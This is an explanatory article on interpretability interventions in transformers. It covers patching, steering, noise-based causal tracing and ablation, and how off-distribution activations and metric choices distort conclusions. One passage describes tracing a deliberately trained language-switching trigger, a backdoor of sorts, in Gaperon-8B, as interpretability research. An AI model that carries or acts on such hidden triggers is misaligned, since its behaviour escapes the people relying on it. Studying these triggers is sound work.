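# When interventions on a neural network's activations distort what they measure

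## Interventions and the model's natural range

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. Researchers can inspect every number in the network, but nobody wrote the procedure it carries out, and reading the numbers seldom reveals it. So researchers run the network on an input, change some of its internal state partway through, and see what happens to the output. If the output changes, the altered part probably had some role in producing the original output.

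Intervening on a network's activations may put the network in a state that no real input would produce. Its response may then depend on peculiarities of the intervention, and a researcher who takes that response as evidence of how the network normally works will be mistaken.

### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token position. The vector has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and many of these experiments use. Each vector starts as a code for the token and its position, and each layer adds to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

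Two kinds of component add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions by giving each earlier position a weight and adding a transformed copy of the stream's contents from positions with large weights. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time and passes the vector through a set of simple nonlinear units. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely that token is to come next.

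An activation is the vector a component outputs on a given input, or the state of the residual stream. Because components only add to the stream, an experimenter can replace one head's contribution without changing the others at that layer. Later layers then compute from the altered sum.

### Four ways to change an activation

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* illustrates interventions with a program whose workings are already known. The program adds three numbers by summing the first two, storing the result as S1, and then adding the third. On the input 1, 3, 5, it stores S1 = 4 and outputs 9. On 4, 5, 6, it stores S1 = 9 and outputs 15. If we run the first input again but overwrite S1 with the 9 from the second run, the output must be 9 + 5 = 14. The same test applies to a neural network that can add three numbers, if a researcher suspects that one of its internal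 vectors encodes the sum of the first two. If the researcher is right, copying that vector from the second run into the first should make the network output 14 as well.

To compare the main kinds of intervention, let t be a component's activation in the run under study, s its activation in a run on a different input, and ĥ the vector the researcher replaces t with.

Ablation removes a component's information:

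ĥ = c

Here c is a value that should carry no information about the current input, such as zeros, the component's average over a reference dataset, or its value on an unrelated input. The choice of c can change the result substantially. If the behaviour persists with c in place, the model could produce it without the component.

Activation patching, also known as an interchange intervention, copies an activation from one run into another:

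ĥ = s

The two inputs are usually a matched pair, a clean prompt that produces the behaviour and a corrupted one that does not. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the pair "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Both prompts are in English and concern a landmark's location, so patching between them identifies the components that process which landmark is named. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the clean activation is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If an answer depends on components A and B together, restoring A alone does not recover the answer, but corrupting A alone is enough to lose it.

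Subspace patching copies only part of the activation:

ĥ = t + P(s − t)

P is a projection onto a few directions. ĥ matches s along those directions and still matches t in every direction at right angles to them. The researcher can choose the directions by hand or train them. Distributed alignment search (DAS) freezes the model's weights and trains the directions until patching along them changes the output as a hypothesis predicts.

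Steering adds a vector:

ĥ = t + αv

The vector v is often the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of prompts, such as those it refuses and those it answers. The coefficient α sets the strength of the intervention. The formula doesn't limit α, and researchers commonly raise it until the intended behaviour appears.

### The indirect object task

Much of the argument over these methods relies on tests on one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The standard score is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the average difference was 3.56,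 and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

A simple rule solves the task: list the names so far, strike out the one that occurs twice, and output what is left. Wang and colleagues identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads that together carry out something like this rule. Such a subset of components is a circuit. They sorted the heads into seven classes. (Head 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.)

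| Class of head | Where it attends in the example | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | from "went" back to the first "John" | copy information about "John" one position along |
| Duplicate token heads | from the second "John" to the first | signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | from the second "John" to "went" | supply the same signal by another route, with the help of the previous token heads |
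| S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | from the final "to" to the second "John" | turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject |
| Name mover heads (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | from the final "to" to "Mary" | copy the name they attend to into the output |
| Negative name mover heads (10.7, 11.10) | from the final "to" to the names | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads (eight heads) | from the final "to", mostly to the names | take over the copying when an ablation disables the name movers |

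Several disputes center on the S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues found that these heads pass on two signals, the identity of the repeated name and its earlier position in the sentence. Either signal can make the name movers attend less to "John", and the position signal has the stronger effect.

When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, 87% of the logit difference remained. That is a good score for a circuit found largely by hand, and the task is still used. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, a May 2026 audit of GPT-2 small, uses it because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and the results can be compared with existing work on the circuit.

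### Why a patch leaves the natural range

A patch inserts values that the model itself produced, so it seems safer than replacing activations with zeros. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching partly because it tends to push the model less far from its usual states. But a patch can still push the model out of those states, as a short geometric argument shows.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give the argument in two dimensions. Suppose that a model's activations have two coordinates, and that the natural ones fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Every point inside the disc occurs on some real input, and no point outside it ever does. Take two points on the edge, a target t = (0, r) and a source s = (r, 0). Patch the first coordinate of s into t. The result is (r, r), and its distance from the origin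 is

√(r² + r²) = r√2,

or about 41% beyond the edge. Each coordinate has a perfectly ordinary value. The trouble is that the two values never occur together, since on the disc a large first coordinate forces a small second one.

Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shapes (those without dents or holes) for which patching is safe are boxes with sides parallel to the patched axes. For patching to be safe, a shape must contain every point that can be made by swapping coordinates between any two of its points. Patching one coordinate after another can produce any combination of the coordinate values that occur in the shape, so a safe shape must contain all those combinations, which makes it a Cartesian product. Balls, ellipsoids and boxes that sit at an angle to the axes don't meet this condition.

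Some sets that are not convex, such as a regular grid of isolated points, also contain every patch between their points. As with the box, this is because any value of one coordinate can occur with any value of the others. This is a strong condition for a trained network, whose internal quantities tend to be correlated because things in the world are. However, the theorem guarantees only that some pairs of points produce a patch outside the shape. For example, two activations near the middle of the disc can exchange coordinates and stay well inside it. How often real patches fall outside, and how far, has to be measured.

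The argument also covers patches of whole components. Here the first coordinate is the output of one head, and the second is the outputs of all the others. After a patch, each may be natural on its own even though no input would produce their sum in the residual stream. In the IOI circuit, for example, the identity signal and the position signal from the S-inhibition heads point to the same name on an ordinary sentence. To measure the signals separately, Wang and colleagues altered one and left the other unchanged, so the name movers received contradictory signals. There was hardly another way to find out which signal matters more, but the name movers were responding to a conflict that does not occur in the task's own sentences.

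### How far real interventions stray

Grant and colleagues also measured the effect in language models, using the earth mover's distance to compare the cloud of natural vectors with the cloud of altered ones. If each cloud is a heap of earth, this distance is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it travels. When the clouds have equally many points, each natural vector is paired with a different altered one so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible, and that average is the earth mover's distance.

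Two samples of natural activations will lie some distance apart simply because they are different samples. Grant and colleagues therefore subtracted a baseline, the distance between one set of natural activations and a second set made up of the real vectors that each intervention should have imitated. Sampling cannot account for the distance that remains.

They applied this to three methods, all on models of Meta's Llama family:

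- Mean-difference patching is steering with a fixed strength: the researcher adds δ, the difference between the average activations in two conditions. Grant and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment by Feng and Steinhardt on how a model keeps track of which attribute in a text belongs to which entity. They used 100 contexts and four token positions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and averaged the distance over all layers.
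- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few candidate features. Here the altered vectors were its reconstructions of 2,000 activations from layer 25 of the same model.
- Boundless DAS is a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to patch. The comparison used 1,000 vectors from a published experiment in which a model judges prices.

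All three methods produced activations that diverged from the natural ones. The mean-difference method did so even though it changed behaviour as intended with high accuracy, so an intervention can have the intended effect without keeping activations in their natural range. Grant and colleagues also plotted the vectors along their two main directions of variation. For the mean-difference plot, they chose the layer with the smallest distance, so the divergence it shows isn't a result of picking the worst layer.

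The SAE result is perhaps the most awkward, because the reconstruction diverges before anyone has edited a feature. A researcher who edits one feature and then inserts the reconstruction therefore introduces both the edit and the reconstruction error. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes the usual remedy, which is to compute this error and add it back so that only the edit remains. The survey notes that the edited activation may still lie outside the model's natural distribution.

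Three set-ups in one family of models are too few to estimate what share of published interventions diverge, but the methods differ enough that divergence is hard to dismiss as a rare accident. Grant and colleagues state explicitly that the measurements do not show that divergence undermined anyone's conclusions. A large change to an activation can have no effect if later layers don't use that direction, while a smaller change in another direction can trigger a computation that real inputs never trigger.

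Researchers can run this kind of comparison on their own experiments. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of where a model stores its confidence in an answer, compares the shifts from its steering, patching and noising with the natural variability of the activations and with a control position. The paper uses this comparison to argue that its results are not off-distribution artifacts.

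### Control, information and use

How much a departure from the model's natural range matters depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. In the slides for a talk on their paper, Grant and colleagues distinguish finding "a computational pathway that does X" from finding "the" pathway that does X. It helps to divide the possible conclusions further, into three.

An intervention can directly test whether a component can control the output. If adding a vector makes a model refuse requests, that result holds whether or not the resulting activations fall within the model's natural range. An engineer who only wants the refusals just needs to check that the intervention also works on new prompts and doesn't harm the model's other behavior.

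A researcher may also claim that a component carries certain information, such as which name occurred twice in a sentence. Part of the evidence can come from runs without interventions, where the researcher trains a simple classifier, or probe, to read the name off the component's natural activations. Patching can add evidence if copying the activation into a run on another sentence changes the model's answer to match. An artifact could make the patching result misleading, but it would not affect the probe's result.

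The strongest conclusion researchers draw from interventions is that the model normally uses the component to produce the behaviour. Because the evidence for this claim about normal runs comes from altered ones, the inference is valid only if later layers treat the altered state as they would treat a natural one. There is no guarantee that they will when the state is outside the natural range. Intervention artifacts therefore threaten this conclusion more than they threaten claims about what the component can control or what information it carries.

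*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its worked example. If a probe can predict refusal from a layer, refusal is decodable there, but the layer may not compute it. If changing the layer changes how often the model refuses, that shows an effect under the tested conditions but does not identify *the* refusal mechanism. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly argue that a well-controlled edit to SAE features supports a causal claim about the edit, but that explaining the unedited computation takes further evidence.

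Adding a steering vector can have a smaller effect than copying in the model's own activations. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave models prompts with ten worked examples whose answers they had shuffled, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then added a steering vector built from prompts with correct examples. For comparison, they replaced the last token's activations, from the chosen layer onward, with the model's own activations from the prompt with correct examples. In Qwen2.5-7B, the vector had 54% of the effect of this replacement on changing present tense to past. In Llama-3.1-8B, it had 82% of the effect on translating English to Spanish.

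The steering vectors were 77 times the size of the typical natural difference between the two prompts in Qwen, and 26 times in Llama. When Shih and colleagues shrank them to natural size, less than 2% of the effect remained. Copying the model's own activation at the chosen layer alone also did almost nothing. The vector controls the answer, but it does not recreate the state that a correct prompt produces at that point. The test covers only one layer and one token position, so the natural state may be spread over several layers or positions. It also covers only one task per model, chosen because steering worked well there.

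Another experiment in the same paper comes much closer to showing that the model uses a representation. Shih and colleagues trained a model to follow a list of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. They then changed one bit of the current state inside the network and left the written text alone. If the model computes from that bit, it should apply the next move to the altered state. It did so in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on another, compared with about 2% for edits of the same rank in random directions. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match, so the edit had not just pushed the model towards a fixed output. Splicing in an activation from a real occurrence of the altered state worked as well as the constructed edit, so the result is unlikely to be an artifact of how the edit was constructed. The test requires a rule that gives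 the correct next step for every possible state, and nobody has such a rule for most behaviours of a language model.

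## Noise as corruption: causal tracing of facts

Activation patching needs a corrupted run, which a researcher can create by adding random noise to the clean prompt instead of writing a matched prompt. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used this method, which they called causal tracing, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where GPT models store facts. They concluded that facts are stored in the MLP layers in the middle of the network. Many researchers still rely on this conclusion, but later work has found that it depends partly on the noise.

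### Tracing a fact

The procedure takes three runs of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the researcher saves every internal state.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random numbers to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, "The Space Needle". (An embedding is the vector that represents a token before the first layer.) The numbers come from a Gaussian, or bell-curve, distribution whose standard deviation is three times that of the embeddings themselves. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
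3. In the restoration run, the subject is still noisy, but the researcher puts back the clean state at one token and one layer and lets the later layers compute from it.

The importance of a state is the probability it brings back:

indirect effect = P(answer, state restored) − P(answer, corrupted)

Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of the network.

Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, completes correctly, using ten noise samples per prompt. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. Restoring states helped in two regions. One was the last layers at the final token, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there. The other was the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where restoring a single state at layer 15 raised the probability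 by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half the drop caused by the noise.

To find out which components were responsible, they restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single layer's output made almost no difference, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They also froze the MLP outputs at their corrupted values while restoring a state at a lower layer, and restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect. Freezing the attention outputs did not cause a comparable loss.

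They concluded that the middle MLP layers retrieve stored facts about a subject when the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. They supported this by editing facts in a single MLP layer. However, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) notes that edits do not always work best at the locations that patching identifies. Some subjects also differ from the average pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the last token.

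Meng and colleagues did check whether the result depended on the form of the noise. They tried a uniform distribution, a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as real embeddings, and noise on an extra token after the subject, and the maps looked similar. But noise of only one standard deviation barely disturbed the answer, so the method needs large noise. A rough calculation shows how large. If embeddings vary around their mean with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions, a typical one lies σ√d from the mean. Independent noise of 3σ moves it to about

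√(dσ² + 9dσ²) = σ√(10d),

or 3.2 times as far out as a real token. And since all these checks replaced one kind of noise with another, none of them could show what would happen with a real alternative subject.

### Replacing the subject with a real one

Zhang and Nanda (2023) made that comparison in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. As an alternative to noise, they used symmetric token replacement, which swaps the key tokens for related ones of equal length, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in". The corrupted prompt is then an ordinary sentence. They built 145 such pairs from the facts used by Meng and colleagues, and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL.

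Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16. With swapped subjects, the peak was hardly visible, whether the metric was probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects. Restoring several layers together also usually gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of their separate effects. This may be because the window blocks corrupted information that would otherwise flow in between the restored layers, or because the layers jointly do something that none does alone.

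Noise doesn't always concentrate the effects more than swapping does. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, swapping the numbers in addition and subtraction problems concentrated the effects up to four times as strongly as noise did, and the two methods nearly agreed on multiplication. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete a range of years with a later year, noise produced a scattered set of heads, while swapping picked out heads 6.9, 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1, all of which earlier studies had also found.

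The IOI task allowed a closer look, because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what many of the heads do. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", either with noise or by replacing it with "Mary". The two methods found nearly the same heads when scored by logit difference, but when scored by probability, noise missed two heads that the swap had found. Noise also made head 0.10, a duplicate token head, appear to harm performance. This head is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy embedding directly, and under noise its usual attention to the first "John" largely disappeared.

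The name movers' attention also changed. On clean prompts, they gave "Mary" 0.58 of their attention on average. The swap kept this pattern with the names' roles exchanged, but noise split the attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". The split alone proves little, because without the second "John" there is no repeated name to rule out, and an ordinary sentence with a third name in that position might also divide the attention.

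Restoring the S-inhibition heads is a better test because they largely determine where the name movers attend. Restoring their clean outputs gave a score of 1.04 after a swap but only 0.49 after noise, where 1 is full recovery. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also reaches the name movers by other routes, which restoring these heads cannot repair. They call the evidence tentative, and it comes from one task in one small model.

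### How the score changes the map

In their causal tracing experiments, Meng and colleagues measured changes in probability, which are not proportional to what components add to the logits. Adding 2 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4. That raises a probability of 0.2% to 1.5%, but a probability of 30% to 76%. A component that always adds the same amount to the logit can therefore look trivial or decisive, depending on how probable the token already is after the corruption and any other patches.

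In GPT-2 XL the choice of score changed which tokens seemed to matter. Zhang and Nanda divided the summed MLP effects at the last subject token by those at the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise and logit difference, the middle tokens had a larger total than the last subject token. The special role that the original hypothesis gives the last subject token therefore depends partly on using probability as the metric.

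Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer, because it cannot fall below zero. After the swap in the IOI task, GPT-2 small gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03 on average, so no patch could lower the average by more than 0.03. Head 11.10, a negative name mover, scored −0.022 and missed the detection cut-off of about −0.027, although it was easy to detect using logit difference. Noise is a less natural corruption than the swap, but it left the original answer at 0.13, which made negative effects easier to detect.

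Logit difference avoids both problems, but it rises whether the right answer's score goes up or the wrong answer's score goes down. A swapped prompt usually makes the model confident in the wrong answer, so a patch that damages the model and flattens its output will look like a partial recovery. *How to use and interpret activation patching* therefore advises checking the two answers' scores separately. Noise also doesn't supply a wrong answer to compare with, so Zhang and Nanda had to take one from the swapped prompt.

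KL divergence measures how far the model's whole output distribution is from the clean run's. It can be computed without choosing a wrong answer for comparison, and it can detect negative components. But it also counts changes unrelated to the fact. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference for most work and consider KL divergence reasonable for finding circuits.

### The case for noise

Corrupting the subject with noise does not require a second prompt. Swapping it requires a comparable subject with the same number of tokens, and Zhang and Nanda accept noise as a fallback when there isn't one.

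A swap also leaves more of the prompt's information in place than noise does. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them misses components that register a political leader, or that the answer should be a country, because both prompts share this information, whereas noise removes all of it.

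So there is another possible explanation for the missing peak in GPT-2 XL. The middle MLP layers may do work that is the same for every landmark, which noise would reveal and a swap would not. Both maps would then be right about different questions. The comparison cannot settle this, because replacing noise with a swap changes two things together: how much information the corruption removes, and how natural the resulting state is. To separate them, one would need a corruption that removes as much as noise does and still leaves ordinary text. (Researchers have also tried tracing with optimised constants in place of noise.)

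Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues come close to such a test in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026). They studied Gaperon-8B, which its developers trained to switch from English to French after a trigger, a certain nine-token Latin phrase. When they replaced the phrase's embeddings with noise, the model produced repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags in 6 of 10 test cases. They then used random English words instead, such as "the" and "of", which remove the trigger just as thoroughly but are common in ordinary text.

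At layers 7, 15 and 31, restoring the clean state at the trigger's last token recovered shares of the effect that differed by no more than roughly 3 percentage points between the two corruptions. At layer 3, it recovered 1% under noise and 47% under ordinary words. Kulumba and colleagues explain that noise had garbled the other trigger positions so badly that heads in the next few layers could not use the restored state. A researcher who had only the noise result would have concluded that nothing important had reached that position by layer 3. Both corruptions destroy the trigger, so the amount of information removed is unlikely to explain the gap.

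Results outside language-only models range from close agreement to complete failure. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) traces how three vision-language models judge whether an image is safe, and compares noise with pairs of images that differ in one small region. Noise gave a weaker contrast, but where it changed the verdict, the layer at which control of the verdict shifts to the final token was within two layers of the image-pair result in every model.

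*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports the worst case, in a network that classifies sprays of particles from physics experiments. Noise at every scale tried, from 0.05 to 2 standard deviations, made the network strongly confident in one class. This reversed the sign of the gap between clean and corrupted runs. Because the recovery score is divided by that gap, scores from noise were no longer comparable with scores from more natural corruptions.

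Some researchers now avoid noise. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that find equations to fit data, uses averages and token replacements instead, and cites Zhang and Nanda in support of this choice. Noise of three standard deviations is still common in work on facts.

### Is the fact in the middle layers?

Recent studies find the original pattern again. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds both regions in four models, including some that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Recall is more spread out in those models. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) uses attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, and finds both regions in every language model tested, but only the later region is active in vision-language models built on top of them. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) treats the role of the middle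 MLP layers as established and uses it to develop a method for making output more factual.

Repeating the experiment with the same kind of noise shows that the pattern is reproducible, but it doesn't answer the objection to noise. Even under noise, the pattern does not hold in every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) traced facts in 17 models. GPT and Llama models showed the expected effect in early MLP layers, but in Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the strongest effects came from attention in the earliest layers.

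However, when Choe and colleagues froze those attention layers at their corrupted values, the effect barely shrank, so two tests based on the same noise gave conflicting results. They concluded that freezing had failed to suppress attention and set outputs to zero instead, which again suggested that attention mattered. Their conclusion may be right, but setting outputs to zero can also put a model in an unnatural state.

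A successful restoration may also fail to identify a precise location. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) studied mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLPs, called experts. They added noise to the subject and restored expert outputs at the final token. In a Qwen3 model, one expert out of 128 accounted for 51.4% of the average recovery at the chosen layer. In Mixtral, the selected expert did worse than the other active expert, and the recovery depended on the pair.

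The most direct challenge to the idea that a fact has one location uses no noise. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They replaced each subject with others of the same type and length, such as Angela Merkel with Bill Gates. They then passed the real subject's state through a few chosen layers, filled the skipped layers with the substitute's states, and searched for a set of layers from which none could be removed without losing the answer.

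The sets of layers usually contained several layers. On average, the necessary information from the subject had been extracted by layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. In Qwen, 79% of the sets skipped at least one layer, compared with 33% in Llama. For about four in five facts, a different set of layers also worked, usually a longer and deeper one. Hochman and colleagues call the view that specific MLP layers store facts "simplistic and misleading".

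The method used by Hochman and colleagues also creates unnatural states, because no ordinary run carries a vector from layer 4 straight to layer 8 while the layers between process a different subject. To test whether this affected their results, they filled the skipped layers with the real subject's earlier state instead of the substitute's. The number of layers needed hardly changed, but the alternative sets ended deeper, at layer 17.7 instead of 13.9 in Llama and 20.9 instead of 18.1 in Qwen. The researchers suggest that the conflicting information had forced the model to compute the answer earlier. They leave open whether the model uses the alternative layers in an ordinary run.

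## Zero, mean and resampling ablation on one circuit

Adding noise to a prompt or swapping its subject corrupts the input, and the effects spread through the whole network. Ablation is more selective because the researcher chooses which components to overwrite. But replacing their activations with zeros, averages or values from another input can give very different results, even in a network small enough to work through by hand.

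### A component that outputs 4 or 6

Suppose a component outputs a = 4 on half of all inputs and a = 6 on the rest, perhaps depending on whether the sentence's subject is singular or plural. The next unit computes ReLU(a − 3), which equals a − 3 when that is positive and 0 otherwise.

| Ablation | Value of a | Output of the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 or 6 | 1 or 3 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 5 | 2 |
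| Resampling | 4 or 6, from another input | 1 or 3 |

The component's output is a constant, 5, plus a difference of −1 or +1. Only the difference carries information about the input. Zero ablation removes both parts. The next unit then outputs 0, which it never does on a real input, and later units that depend on it being active may fail even if they don't use the singular-plural distinction. Mean ablation removes the difference and keeps the constant. Resampling also keeps the constant but replaces the difference with the one from another input.

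Resampling gives the next unit only values that it receives on real inputs, but those values may be inconsistent with the rest of the prompt. Suppose a second component, b, registers the same distinction and always equals a, and a later unit computes |a − b|, which is always 0 on real inputs. If we ablate a, the later unit outputs 4 or 6 under zero ablation, 1 under mean ablation, and 0 or 2 under resampling. Any of the methods can therefore activate a unit that is inactive on real inputs.

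Another weakness of mean ablation is that giving the next unit its average input doesn't produce its average output, unless the unit is linear over the range in question. In the table, both are 2, but only because 4 and 6 lie above the threshold of 3. If the next unit computed ReLU(a − 5), it would output 0 or 1 on real inputs, or 0.5 on average, while mean ablation would give 0.

### The case for each method

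Zero ablation tests whether the network can produce the behaviour without any output from the component. It needs no reference dataset, and it suits a researcher who wants to find everything the behaviour depends on, including components that do the same thing on every prompt. The main objection is that zero is arbitrary, because nothing in training makes it a neutral output for a component. Performance may drop because later layers depend on the part of the component's output that is the same on every prompt, rather than on the information it carries.

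Mean ablation helps isolate one task. If every prompt in the reference dataset ends where a name should come next, averaging keeps whatever the component contributes to ordinary grammar and to predicting a name, and removes the information that differs between prompts. But the average may be a vector that no input produces, as 5 is in the example.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation against advocates of causal scrubbing, a form of resampling guided by a hypothesis. They object that averages can push a model off distribution, affect its performance unpredictably and remove variation it depends on. The paper concedes that mean ablation is the weaker test. In early experiments, its circuits held up much less well when irrelevant units could take any value they have on the pretraining data. It argues that the drawbacks of using the mean are acceptable,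 and that mean ablation gives much more complete circuits than activation patching does. The second claim fits the earlier example of the two political leaders, where a matched prompt left shared information in place and so hid the components that supply it.

Resampling inserts values that the model really produces, but those values may carry a particular wrong answer. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give a clear example. Pythia-2.8B, a language model, had to name an athlete's sport from three possibilities, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it scored roughly that. When they resampled from prompts about athletes in a different sport, accuracy was 0%, both for the fully ablated model and for a circuit from earlier research. The model wasn't guessing under resampling, because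 the inserted activations pointed to another sport. (The earlier researchers had wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, not to describe a complete circuit, so the 0% does not refute them.)

A reader of the paper asked its authors whether anyone would want mean ablation except as a cheap substitute for resampling. The reply was that resampling costs no more, and that the mean is useful precisely because it does not favour one corrupt output. The reader had been thinking of a more expensive procedure, which tries every corrupted input and averages the results. In symbols, let x be the clean input, y the activation that replaces the original, and f the model's output. The expensive procedure computes

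E[f(x, y)],

the average output over all possible replacements. Mean ablation computes f(x, E[y]), and a single resampling computes f(x, y) for one y. In the version of the example with a threshold of 5, the expensive procedure gives 0.5, the mean gives 0, and one resampling gives 0 or 1. On this view mean ablation and single resampling are both shortcuts to the same quantity, with different errors. A researcher can reduce the error of resampling by drawing more samples, but more data will not remove the error that comes from averaging before a nonlinear step.

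### What the reference dataset keeps

Mean ablation and resampling both depend on a reference dataset. For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues used the ABC dataset, whose sentences follow the same templates but contain three different names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These sentences have no correct answer because no name occurs twice.

Averaging a head's output over ABC sentences keeps what the head contributes on every sentence of that form. It removes information about which names appear and that one of them is repeated. If Wang and colleagues had averaged over ordinary IOI sentences, where a name always occurs twice, the average would have kept any constant signal that a name was repeated. A head that supplies only this signal could then have looked unnecessary.

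Two experiments that both use resampling can have different baselines, because the dataset also determines which wrong answer, if any, the new activations favour. ABC sentences use unrelated names, so on average they should favour neither of the two names in the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda's swap replaces the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the correct answer and so pushes the model towards the competing name.

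The circuit's score also depends on the size of the dataset. Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven examples per template, and Miller and colleagues found that the score rose steadily as they enlarged the dataset. One likely reason is that a small average still partly reflects the particular sentences in it. If activations vary independently with standard deviation σ, an average of seven has a standard deviation of σ/√7, or 38% of σ, compared with 10% for an average of 100.

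### One circuit, many scores

Wang and colleagues' score of 87% for the IOI circuit is a measure of faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that remains when a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit:

faithfulness = 100% × (logit difference with the rest ablated) / (logit difference of the full model).

A score above 100% means the circuit favours the correct name more strongly than the full model does, and a score below 0% means it favours the wrong name.

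Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and varied how they tested it. One choice was whether to ablate nodes or edges. A node is a whole component, and ablating it changes what every later component receives. An edge is the connection from one component to one later component. Because the residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can change a head's contribution to what a single later head reads without changing its contribution to what the others read.

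| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Resample from ABC sentences instead of using their mean | Lower (statistically significant for nodes, not for edges) |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Use more ABC sentences for the mean | Higher |
| Test sentences in the order "John and Mary … John" instead of "Mary and John … John" | Higher |
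| Compute a percentage for each prompt and then average | Much higher |

Some combinations scored above 100% and others below 0%. Ablating edges at the token positions that Wang and colleagues specified matches their hypothesis most closely, because they described the circuit as a set of connections, but the median score for this test was well over 100%. They had tested nodes instead. With a different test, they might have trusted the circuit less or included different connections.

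A circuit's score can depend heavily on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. If we average the logit differences before dividing, the circuit recovers 4/4.1, or 98%. If we divide first, it recovers 75% on one prompt and 1,000% on the other, which averages to 538%. A prompt on which the full model has almost no preference can dominate the second calculation. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

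Scores also varied widely on less extreme prompts, with the middle half of scores spanning up to 50 percentage points. A circuit can therefore match the model on average without matching it on many individual sentences, because its overshoots and undershoots cancel. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

The IOI circuit isn't unusual in this respect. The same paper compared seven earlier studies, and each had used a different combination of methods. It also retested a circuit that completes Python documentation in a small attention-only model. The circuit's discoverers had resampled whole nodes. They would have had less confidence in it if they had resampled edges instead, and might have had more if they had mean-ablated edges.

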